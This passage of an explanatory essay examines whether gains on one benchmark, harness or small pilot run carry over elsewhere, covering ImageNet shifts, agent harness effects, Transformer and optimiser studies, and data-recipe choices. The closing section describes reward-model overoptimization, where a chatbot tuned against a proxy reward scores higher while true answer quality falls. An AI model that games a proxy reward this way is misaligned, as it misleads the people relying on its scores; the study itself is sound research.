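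Even this fit is too loose to rank models half a point apart. If the models' accuracies on the new test have a standard deviation of 8 points, an R² of 0.996 means that predicted accuracies are typically off by about half a point.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. Images of two classes are points in a space with d dimensions, and each class forms a round cloud with spread σ. In the new data, the distance between the classes is α times as large and the spread is γ times as large. The centres of the clouds also move by an amount β in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

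|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The changes in distance and spread affect every classifier in the same proportion, which produces the line. The random movement has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on. In the researchers' simulation, α was 0.7 and γ was 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the old data would then get about 82% on the new data, and one with 98% would get about 92%.

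The theory also suggests when the linear relationship should fail. For example, plain random noise swamps the directions in which real images vary least, and models differ in how much they use those directions. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied in the same directions as the images.

The worst case was Camelyon17, a dataset for finding tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

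The line relating ImageNet accuracy to results on new data can also differ between kinds of model. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports one line for ordinary image classifiers and another for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. ImageNet accuracy predicted results on most new test sets within each group, but a vision-language model could do better on new data than an ordinary classifier with higher ImageNet accuracy. On one especially hard test set, the correlation across both groups dropped to zero. The seriousness of a model's ImageNet mistakes, measured by how far apart the right and wrong labels are in a tree of categories, predicted results better than accuracy did. A line fitted to past models may therefore give wrong predictions for new ones when developers change how they train them.

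### When a higher score means worse results elsewhere

Suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that tells them apart only by the background will be right 95% of the time. In a second collection with the backgrounds swapped, it will be right 5% of the time. A model that recognises the animals themselves with 90% accuracy in both collections will score lower than the first model on the first collection but much higher on the second.

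Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found milder versions of this reversal in practice. (In-distribution, or ID, data resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution, or OOD, data doesn't.) They took ten copies of a network, trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds but otherwise identical, and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, varying the seed and the length of training. For nearly every copy, the retrained versions that did slightly better on hospitals in the training data did worse on the new one.

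They then trained 24,000 more versions with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals and the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the downward slope. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled the ten copies and kept only the versions trained for the same length of time. This left a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one.

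The differences on familiar hospitals were small, though, and the clearest evidence came from models that the researchers had deliberately made unusual. Reversals are unlikely to occur everywhere, but the researchers also found them, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets using well-known training methods. In two of the datasets, the model often scored best on the original data at one point in training and best on new data at another. A developer who stops training when the validation score peaks would then miss the version that transfers best.

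Mislabelled training data can also stop a gain from carrying over to other data. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using details that have nothing to do with the correct label, which may do little harm until those details change. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that label noise combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a shifted one negative.

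### ImageNet progress on real-world datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found something close to setting B, where the order roughly holds but the gains fade. Earlier work had found that better ImageNet models also did better on 12 other image datasets, but all 12 came from the web, like ImageNet itself. Fang and colleagues instead chose six datasets collected for practical purposes: automatic-camera photographs of wild animals, eye scans, images of proteins in cells, pictures of skin lesions, pictures of diseased cassava leaves, and satellite images.

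They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each one further on the new task. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, mostly tested models on new data without training them on it.

Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results, but this relationship was much weaker among the models above 70%. For those models, ten more points on ImageNet went with about 2.9 more points on the protein images, 1.1 on the wild animals, and no more than half a point on any of the other four. The correlations were also weak, but partly because these models covered a narrow range of ImageNet accuracy, so the slopes are better evidence. They suggest that early progress on ImageNet carried over to practical tasks but later progress often did not.

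Fang and colleagues checked whether the practical tasks had room for improvement by looking at Kaggle competitions, where many teams had already tried to get the best possible result. The eye-scan task did have room. The winning team scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while the researchers' ResNet-50, an older network, reached 0.896 after they added training images, increased the image size and varied the colours and angles more. The deeper ResNet-152 has a better ImageNet score but did no better on the eye scans, at 0.890.

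### ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have preferred the same network designs if they had spent the 2010s competing on a completely different dataset. Hardt defends the ranking view, so the study partly tested his own position.

ImageNot kept the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, and changed almost everything else. It uses none of ImageNet's categories, and its images come from a huge web collection, whereas ImageNet's came largely from the photo site Flickr. Software picked an image for a category if the image's caption was close in meaning to the category's dictionary definition, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to tell which of the two datasets an image came from, and it was right 97% of the time.

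The ImageNot study trained nine well-known designs from scratch on its dataset, from AlexNet to recent networks. It fixed the rules for adjusting models in advance and gave every design the same budget, to keep anyone who knew the ImageNet ranking from adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

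From AlexNet to the best design, accuracy rose by about half on both datasets, from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The gain was smaller on ImageNot when measured in percentage points (about 20, compared with 28) or in the reduction in errors (about a third, compared with 65%). Label errors could explain why the accuracy ratios match. If about 30% of ImageNot's test labels were wrong at random, accuracies of 57% and 85% would appear as about 40% and 60%. Wrong test labels can't fully explain the match, because the designs also trained on noisy labels and ImageNot's images are more varied, but the example shows how they can lower every score without changing the ranking.

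The ImageNot result supports the ranking view more strongly than the ImageNet replication does. The replication tested models trained on ImageNet, using new images from the same website and with the same categories. Any of these similarities could have preserved the models' order, and ImageNot removed all of them.

This evidence has limits. Some of the designs were so close in accuracy that random variation could have swapped their ranks. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs partly because popular software libraries offered them, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become so popular.

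*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) avoids that problem by using 500 randomly chosen designs, trained from scratch on ImageNet and on other datasets, including one of insects and one of power lines. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, accuracy on the other datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was stronger when the networks had trained on ImageNet first. Using versions of ImageNet with fewer categories alongside the original improved the average correlation with other datasets by a factor of 2.5, which suggests that the number of categories matters. ImageNot has as many categories as ImageNet, but the datasets that Fang and colleagues used had between 2 and 28, which may be partly why the gains faded on them.

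### Four conditions for transfer

Together, these results suggest that a gain on one test should transfer to another if success on both depends on the same qualities, the tests are similarly difficult, neither contains a shortcut that the other lacks, and nobody has optimised heavily for only one of them. All four conditions need some adjustment to fit the evidence.

Settings that look different can still share causes of success. Among the tasks that Fang and colleagues studied, ImageNet gains carried over best to microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. They carried over less well to images of wild animals, although ImageNet contains many animals. The subject of the images is a poor guide to whether a gain will carry over, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

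Models can keep their order on a new test even if its difficulty differs from the original's. ImageNot was much harder than ImageNet, but it ranked models in the same order. The new test does have to separate the models, which MNIST no longer does. A test that nearly every model fails can't separate them either.

A shortcut that exists in only one setting upsets the ranking of models if some rely on it more than others. If every model relied equally on one hospital's way of staining tissue, they would all do worse at a new hospital, but their order could stay the same. A change of background doesn't always upset the ranking. In the automatic-camera photographs studied by Miller and colleagues, new locations had different views and lighting, yet R² was still 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet. It was 0.54 among models trained only on the camera photographs.

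The main network designs that came out of the competition on ImageNet also worked on ImageNot, so gains can transfer even after heavy optimisation. Transfer seems to depend more on the type of change people search for than on how much they search. A better network design can help on many datasets, unlike learning the labelling habits of one dataset.

The best ImageNet models seem to have eventually begun to learn the original annotators' labelling habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy under the original labels and under a more careful new set. For the weaker half of the models, the two rose together. For the stronger models the relationship weakened, and some of their predictions agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. On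 such images, a model that already recognises what is in the picture can still raise its score by learning which label the annotators tended to choose.

### The harness as a setting

Language-model agents work through a task in many steps and need a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a gain found in one harness may not appear in another.

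Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points and shows the two models' scores ranging from about 55% to 72% across three harnesses. It also reports that the largest differences in scores came from the choice of provider, the company that runs the model for its customers.

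Changing the harness can also change the ranking, because these two models' scores did not shift by the same amount. If one pair of harnesses produced both of the largest differences, a model that was 3 points ahead in one harness could be 1 point behind in the other. The risk is greater when each developer reports results from its own harness, because a lead of 10 points might come entirely from the difference in harnesses.

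Harness changes can also distort trends. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026. A chart that combined scores from before and after the upgrade, without re-running the old models, would probably show a jump caused by the new harness rather than by better models.

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out how unfamiliar games behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, for $19,000.

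The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they retain. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. This mattered more than the reasoning effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

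Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had also published this comparison, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the gap between the two models was about 55 points, rather than the 92 implied by the news reports.

Sol would also have benefited from a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. If those settings also tripled the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%, and Astra's lead with the extra memory would be more than 75 points. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's tests may have differed from ARC Prize's, but it suggests that the two models would rank the same in both harnesses, though the size of the improvement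 would differ.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the purpose. Using one harness for all models removes an unfair advantage, but may penalise a model whose developer trained it to build on its earlier reasoning. Someone who wants to know what customers can do with Astra should test it with the memory features they will use. Anyone comparing Astra with another company's model has to decide whether those features count as part of the product.

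### Do rankings of agents survive a change of harness?

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some evidence on this from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to save money by running agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting their full results. In the most relevant test, Ndzomga chose the tasks and fitted the predictions using agents from all harnesses except one, then predicted the results of agents in the remaining harness.

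The predicted rankings lost much less accuracy than the predicted scores when the harness was unfamiliar. With the best method for each benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.92 in an unfamiliar harness, compared with 0.96 among agents that shared a harness. R² for the scores fell from 0.89 to 0.65. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² became negative, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

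About 90% of pairs of agents were also in the right order in the unfamiliar harness. These figures are somewhat high because they come from the best method on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlation was 0.87, R² was 0.50 and about 87% of pairs were in the right order.

The most reliable method used only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. Using only the hardest tasks gave a rank correlation of 0.64 across all the tests. When almost every agent fails a task, the few successes depend largely on luck, so the agents' ranking is weak evidence of their ability.

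Ndzomga's results fit the ranking view, but they don't show that a model keeps its rank when the harness changes. He asked whether some of an agent's results predict the rest in the same harness. The selected tasks also count towards the full score, which makes the two scores more likely to agree. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that use a computer's command line, 39 of the 89 tasks were selected. A direct test would run the same models in several harnesses and compare their rankings. Seven of the eight benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, too few to show how often rankings change.

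## Do gains found in small experiments survive in large models?

Developers can't afford to test every idea on a full-sized model. Suppose a final training run costs $100 million. Testing 100 ideas at that size would cost $10 billion, but testing them in small pilot runs that each use a thousandth of the compute would cost $10 million. The developer then adopts the idea with the lowest loss in the pilot runs, so loss in a small model serves as a proxy for loss in a large one.

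Small models take much less compute to train because compute grows faster than model size. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If developers give larger models proportionally more text, compute grows with the square of N, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a hundredth of the compute to train.

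### When scaling curves cross

Suppose two training methods have the following reducible loss (the part above the floor):

A: 1.00 × C^(−0.10)

B: 1.05 × C^(−0.12)

C is compute, in multiples of the pilot's compute.

| Compute | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pilot) | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

A leads in the pilot, but B's loss falls faster. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.05, which gives C = 1.05^50, or about 11.5 times the pilot's compute. At 1,000 times, B's reducible loss is about 9% lower. If the floor is 1.9, the total losses are 2.40 for A and 2.36 for B, and A would need about 2.4 times as much compute to close that small gap. In the pilot, B needed about 50% more compute to match A.

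Repeating the pilot would not reveal the mistake, because A really is better at that size. A second pilot with three times the compute would give a hint, since A's lead would shrink from 5% to 2.7%. But if chance variation between training runs changed the measured leads to 4% and 3.7%, the curves would seem to cross at millions of times the pilot's compute, and the developer would probably ignore B.

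If both methods had the same exponent, their curves would never cross, and the method that was better in the pilot would be better at every size. So how far developers can trust pilots depends on how often exponents differ and whether the gaps between methods are larger than the noise.

### Changes to the Transformer

Most current language models use a neural network design from 2017 called the Transformer. Researchers have proposed many modifications to it, but few have been widely adopted. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each with an ordinary Transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly equal. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question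 answering and translation.

Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or were originally developed in the same codebase. The success of that last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the software.

The researchers asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the new code. Six replied, all confirming that it was correct. Every model also used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters), which may not have suited every modification. So the researchers tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps. Other modifications might have gained more from tuning.

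Narang and colleagues compared implementations at a single size, so their results don't show whether gains fade as models grow. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and retested some at 3 billion. (They count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline.) They judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. At the smaller size, only Softpick and HybridNorm beat the baseline after a correction for testing so many modifications at once.

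Even those two results are shaky. The correction treats the random variation between runs as known exactly, but the researchers estimated it from three runs of the baseline. Softpick led by only 0.9 percentage points. Comparing its three runs with the baseline's three gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19, the number of tests, raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Nine other modifications finished training at that size, and each stayed on the same side of the baseline as at 1.2 billion. Seven of them beat the baseline at both sizes, but their ranking at 1.2 billion did not predict their ranking at 3 billion (the rank correlation was −0.27). Most of the seven had scored within a few tenths of a point of each other at 1.2 billion, so luck could explain much of the change in order.

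In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) covered a much wider range of sizes, training over 100 models with ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best design changed with size. The ordinary Transformer generally improved fastest with added compute, even though it wasn't always the best at a given size. For example, its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, crossed those of the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, as the models grew.

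| Size | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million parameters) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (218–223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer's early lead is small, and at the "small" size it also had more parameters and used more compute. Single results can also be erratic. Another variant, the GLU-Transformer, beat the ordinary Transformer at four of the five sizes but was 4 points behind at the "large" size. The evidence that the Evolved Transformer falls behind is stronger, because it trailed on SuperGLUE and had a higher loss at all three larger sizes.

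### Loss and benchmark scores can come apart

A design with a good loss can still do badly on tasks. Tay and colleagues tested the MLP-Mixer, which partly replaces the Transformer's way of combining information from different words. Its loss improved with each increase in model size, from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, fell from 65.4 to 57.3.

Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to benchmark accuracy, even when model size stays the same. A model modified to use Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Such large gaps occurred mainly with changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different words. Loss was a better guide for other changes. One change to the connections between layers raised the loss by 13%, and benchmark accuracy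 fell about as much as that increase would suggest.

A developer who extrapolates loss from a pilot therefore assumes that the ranking by loss will hold at the larger size and that lower loss there will mean better performance on tasks.

### Optimisers and weak baselines

An optimiser is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Researchers have claimed that newer optimisers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but few developers had adopted them by 2025. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these claims relied on a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed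 while being no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers tuned 11 optimisers separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach each other optimiser's final loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the other optimiser needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

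The best rival optimisers were at most about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and their advantage shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The saving in training text therefore fell from 29% to 9%. At the larger size, the gain no longer showed up on benchmarks. With the most training text, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the model trained with Muon, a leading rival, averaged 67.0%.

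The amount of training text per parameter also mattered. Muon usually did best at the standard amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, but other new optimisers beat it at eight or more times that amount. A pilot can therefore mislead even at the right model size if it uses too little text. Stopping runs early is also risky, because the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed late in training.

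Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They didn't train a model that large, and the prediction depends on how well they tuned Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters they used hyperparameters predicted from smaller models, and they checked those hyperparameters with a full search only for AdamW. If the predicted hyperparameters were less accurate for Muon, part of its apparent decline would be due to poor tuning.

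*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports that explanation. With different rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The two studies cover nearly the same sizes, so the shrinking gain is probably not inherent to these optimisers. Neither study shows what happens in models a hundred times larger.

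### Speed-run contests

Muon became known through the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants must reach a loss below 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI system for scientific research, reports that the winning time has fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, and claims a new record of 95.2 seconds for the system.

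The record is now about 28 times faster than the first entry, but better training methods account for only part of this. The contest measures time, so entrants also benefit from using the chips more efficiently. Aster's improvement came from reducing memory traffic and unnecessary recalculation. Gains like this depend on the hardware and the sizes of the calculations, so a developer would have to measure them again on a large model.

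The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a much larger model. This shows that an idea from a speed-run can be useful at scale, but not how often that happens, because people remember Muon and forget the tricks that failed.

Small contests can also miss good ideas. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) used a strong speed-run program to test learned activation functions. An activation function is a simple calculation inside each layer that designers usually fix in advance, but a learned one is shaped by training. The change helped little in the smallest model, with two layers, but helped consistently in all the deeper ones, up to 12 layers. It also added much more computing time in larger models, so the lower loss might not be worth it.

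### Choosing training data

Developers also use small models to choose between collections of training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They prepared 25 collections, or data recipes, varying the sources and how strictly they removed duplicates and low-quality pages. They then trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe.

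The researchers compared 25 recipes, which make 300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute. They were wrong on about 60 pairs.

Some of those errors came from noise, since two runs on the same recipe could differ by as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks, even at the largest size. Others may have come from crossing curves. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross but found it hard to tell real crossings from chance. In principle, a curve fitted to several small models can predict a crossing, but it can also extrapolate noise. They tried eight ways of fitting and extrapolating such curves, and none gave better decisions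 for the same compute than ranking recipes at one size.

The choice of score mattered a lot. Small models fail most coding problems, so their accuracy is almost no help in telling which recipe is better. When the researchers instead scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, decisions about two coding benchmarks went from little better than guessing to about 80% correct. Changing the score didn't work for two mathematics benchmarks, where small models still predicted large-model accuracy poorly.

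Hyperparameters also affect whether small-scale results hold in large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small and large models often ranked data recipes differently at standard learning rates. When the small models used a learning rate below 0.0001, the rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three designs tested. A developer should therefore check that the pilot used a suitable learning rate before concluding that a data recipe doesn't scale.

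A smaller test compared recipes for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for recipes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tried some of them on one with 7 billion. The top two recipes switched order on the larger model but remained nearly tied, at 51.92 and 51.90. Another recipe was 5.9 points behind the leader on the small model and less than 0.2 behind on the larger one. The search on the small model had found good recipes, but its scores greatly exaggerated some of the differences between them.

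### Estimates of algorithmic progress

If a method's advantage depends on model size, estimates of algorithmic progress do too. Ho and colleagues found that language models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

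The researchers began by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing older networks with the Transformer, suggested a 21.7-fold total, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their benefits overlapped. Even with estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested, the researchers got a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

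They then looked for gains that grow with compute, and the largest came from switching to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, but to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, the projected gain was 352-fold.

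The other growing gain came from correcting a mistake based on small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the formula gave large models too little text. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. The two formulas work about equally well at the sizes tested in 2020, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer one was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

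Changes that help equally at every size contributed a factor of about 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two gains that grow with size account for 88% of this total. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Better training data, many smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

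An estimate of progress can therefore keep rising even when nobody invents anything. In the example with methods A and B, A needs about 0.61 × C^0.2 times as much compute as B to match it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, B's advantage over A would grow by about 33% a year, because 4.1^0.2 is 1.33. Someone who used A as the reference would report steady algorithmic progress, but someone who compared each year's model with the previous year's method would report none.

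Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year as compute increases when the baseline is an LSTM, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two. Anyone estimating algorithmic progress therefore needs to state both the reference method and the amount of compute.

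How the gains from an algorithm change with scale matters for forecasts of AI systems taking over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticises the usual model, in which capability is the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute. In that model, better algorithms raise capability immediately. If they instead help only with enough compute to exploit them, automated research might produce much better algorithms whose benefits arrive only as developers build more data centres.

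Gundlach and colleagues say it is conclusively established that past progress was biased towards large scales, which is too strong. Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so they probably extrapolated the curves by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. They also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, and say that better hyperparameters might reduce the gap. Wen and colleagues' results show how much an under-tuned baseline can exaggerate a gain. The two growing gains still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, but the exact factor of 352 deserves little confidence.

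### Are small-scale rankings reliable enough?

Defenders of small pilots can accept most of this evidence, because a developer needs only a good option at a reasonable cost, not a perfect ranking. *DataDecide* suggests that pilots can provide this for training data. If scores at the two sizes follow a joint normal distribution, ranking 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Choosing the recipe that scores best among 25 in the pilot would then give, on average, about 81% of the improvement over a typical recipe that a perfect choice would give.

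Some small-scale results have also lasted. SwiGLU, an activation function, and RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, both did well in Narang and colleagues' tests at 223 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues now list both as standard parts of a modern Transformer. Developers would have had reason to drop them if they did obvious harm, though their popularity doesn't prove that they help in the largest models.

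This defence works best for familiar kinds of choices over moderate increases in compute. *DataDecide*'s largest models used about 50 times as much compute as its 150-million-parameter ones, but only about a twentieth of the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues used. The results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest pilots are a riskier guide to new designs than to small adjustments, because the largest historical gain was modest in small models. Extensive searching in pilots can also favour tricks that work only there. For example, a method that AI agents developed in small experiments did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model.

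Developers can reduce the risk by testing in stages. Suppose a developer runs 100 pilots, each with a thousandth of the final run's compute, then retests the best five with 30 times as much compute each. The pilots use 10% of the final run's compute and the retests another 15%. Method B, 5% behind in the pilot, would be about 2% ahead in the retest. But the developer would learn this only if B was among the best five, so keeping a few ideas that are slightly behind helps, especially if their loss is falling faster than the leader's.

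## What scaling curves can reveal about divergence

Developers use scaling curves mainly to predict how larger models will perform, but the curves can also help detect divergence. When researchers can measure the target, they can plot it beside the proxy as optimisation pressure rises and see where the two diverge. They have no such measure for general capability, but they can plot benchmark scores against training compute and check whether newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute.

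### Reward models under pressure

Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjust a chatbot to get high scores from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true quality of the answers changes during this optimisation. Collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They then used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This let them optimise a chatbot against a proxy and check the gold reward at any point.

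In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. The researchers measured pressure by the KL divergence, which compares the probability p that the optimised system gives to each answer with the probability p₀ that the starting model gave it:

KL = Σ p(answer) × ln( p(answer) / p₀(answer) )

For best-of-n they calculated this as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold reward followed

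R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value of zero at twice that distance. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
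| 7 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Between d = 5 and d = 10, the proxy score doubles while the entire true gain disappears. This example illustrates only the shape of the curve, because best-of-n needs about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For the peak to fall within the tested range, β must be larger. At β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers.

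The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The proxy score was harder to model. Its curve looked roughly straight, but a linear fit predicted it poorly.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's parameters to raise its proxy score, a different formula fitted better:

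R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

With reinforcement learning, the reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so it declines more gradually. Reinforcement learning also moved the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the same KL represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

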